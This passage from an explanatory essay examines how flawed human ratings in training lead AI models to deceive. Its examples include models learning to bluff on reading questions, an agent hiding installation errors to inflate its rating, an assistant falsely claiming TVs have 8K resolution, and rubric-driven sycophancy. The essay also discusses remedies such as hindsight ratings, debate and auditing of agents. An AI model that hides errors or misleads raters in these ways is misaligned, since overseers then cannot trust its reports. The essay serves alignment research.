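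A more serious objection is that the reading model may never have seen the passage during training. The paper's summary of the training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. Without the passage, the model would have had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and training would have strongly rewarded bluffing. The experiment would then show what happens when people rate a model on questions it mostly can't answer. This is a real danger, but the experiment wouldn't show that the same training has such a large effect on a model that can do the task.

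The programming result has a different weakness. The experimenters rewarded the model for passing easy tests, and the people who then judged it also relied on easy tests. This makes the result less surprising, but the reward approximated human ratings reasonably well. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between human verdicts and results on the full set of tests.

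The experimenters also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, and false positives increased much less. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the problem. But the models had only seven billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the effect would grow or shrink with the far more capable models of 2026.

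### Raters who see only part of the work

The students could at least read the whole program, but a rater judging an AI agent's long computer task may see only a summary or a log of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training does when raters judge sensibly but see only part of the work.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software. The agent can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that hides error messages. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the agent never tried it.

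To see how this goes wrong, suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a visible failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. Skipping the installation is worth 0. On average, an agent that shows errors is worth 1 point, or (6 − 4)/2, and one that hides them is worth 0.

Now suppose the rater thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and a 90% chance of meaning that the agent skipped the step. She values the empty log at −0.6, so the agent that hides errors seems to be worth (6 − 0.6) / 2 = 2.7 on average. She therefore rates it above the honest agent, by 2.7 to 1. For the honest agent to get the higher rating, she would have to believe that more than two thirds of empty logs hide a failure.

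Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where the model makes its work look better than it is by increasing how much the rater overestimates it. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the model wastes effort proving that its work is good. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. Suppose training on partial views leads to behaviour that raters consider ideal but isn't. Lang and colleagues prove that this behaviour must have at least one of these faults when compared with truly ideal behaviour that raters score lower. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

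The theory generously assumes that raters choose according to the expected value of what they see. It doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, since hiding the error message earns more reward.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed when they saw each log could correct for this. Such a correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. But developers don't usually know what raters believed, and sometimes the ratings don't contain the necessary information. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, developers can't learn from any number of ratings how much the user would mind the hiding.

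### What the remedies still ask of people

Developers could hire better raters, such as the trained and well-motivated pool that Hosking and colleagues suggest, or specialists, who would certainly know more than crowdworkers. But the students who checked programs for Wen and colleagues already had relevant training, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in papers from their own field. Specialists with no time limit are more reliable, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale training.

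Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria that raters apply separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This could stop a pleasant tone from outweighing a factual error, but it doesn't help raters find the error. Their overall impression can also affect how they apply each criterion. Hosking and colleagues showed this by sometimes giving crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it less factual, despite instructions to judge its facts independently of the request.

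Somebody must also choose the criteria, and well-meant criteria can reward the wrong behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose rubric emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. This model wrongly agreed with users about three percentage points more often than one whose judge's rubric played down those values. The researchers had deliberately selected values that seemed likely to have this effect; values chosen at random sometimes raised wrongful agreement and sometimes lowered it.

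Automatic checks don't depend on a rater's judgment. A program passes or fails a test no matter how confident its author sounds, but someone still has to write the tests. The programming model's reward was an automatic check, but it used only two easy tests, which were not enough to make the model's programs correct. Rewarding the model for passing all the tests, an average of 34 per problem, worked much better.

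Sometimes people can judge an answer much better after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used this idea to train shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, but the simulated customer couldn't. In ordinary training, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In *hindsight* training, the customer chose a product, learned whether it met their needs, and only then gave a rating.

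The researchers scored each purchase by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked what the customer wanted scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but their average score fell below zero, whereas both rose when it was trained on hindsight ratings. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings told the truth.

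This works because the rater no longer has to predict the outcome from what the assistant said. A second model simulated the outcomes, and although it could make mistakes, the assistant's claims didn't influence the simulated outcomes. Goldman's case for track records also depends on checking claims after the event. The training data came from simulated customers, but Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight training improved outcomes and satisfaction in a study with real people.

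Hindsight is less useful when outcomes take decades to appear or when experts still disagree about them, as they do about lockdowns. A simulation can provide an outcome sooner, but if nobody knows what would really happen, someone has to decide whether to trust the simulation, which is again a judgment about an expert's claim.

Debate leaves the final decision with the rater but makes her more likely to get it right. The improvement that Khan and colleagues found with hidden stories would increase the correct answer's lead from 0.41 to 1.99. But most of Carro and colleagues' judges who began with the false general belief were still wrong after the debate. If all the raters shared that belief, training on their verdicts would still favour the wrong answer.

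Both results are averages over several questions, so they don't show which answer would win on each one. The debaters also had not been trained on the judges' verdicts, and such training can lead to judge hacking.

### Research on the raters themselves

Much of this work tries to improve the model or the training procedure, although the errors begin with people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that developers have rarely used what psychologists already know about judgment. For example, adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer. People also often stop searching once they find something good enough, which may be why a rater stops checking a program after three successful tests.

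In its research agenda, AISI treats systematic human error as a problem of designing the rating process. It assumes that a model has more knowledge than its raters, that people could in principle discover how good its answers are, and that any AI assistants helping the raters are also weaker than the model. It then asks which rating processes would still produce good training signals, including whether raters should discuss an answer before scoring it, whether many quick ratings are better than fewer careful ones, and whether people ignore an AI assistant's advice too often or follow it too readily.

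One proposal is to give more weight to confident ratings. This helps when confident raters are right more often, but training may weaken that link. Wen and colleagues found that after the model was trained on the reading task, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Weighting by confidence would have given those mistakes more influence.

AISI also wants to study people who audit AI agents for rare but serious misbehaviour. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and an auditor catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions she will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Even a skilled auditor may stop taking alarms seriously when more than nine in ten are false. Long stretches of harmless activity also make it hard to pay attention.

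In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues describe five limits on human supervision:

- People's judgments are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
- They can pay attention to only so much.
- They are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can verify only what their expertise allows.

More expertise would mainly help with the last of these. When raters disagree about values, a 60–40 split may not mean that anyone has made a mistake. Some may want a short answer and others a thorough one, or they may disagree about what is right. The reward formula gives the same lead of 0.41 whatever the reason for the split, so a developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether 40% of the raters were wrong or wanted something else.
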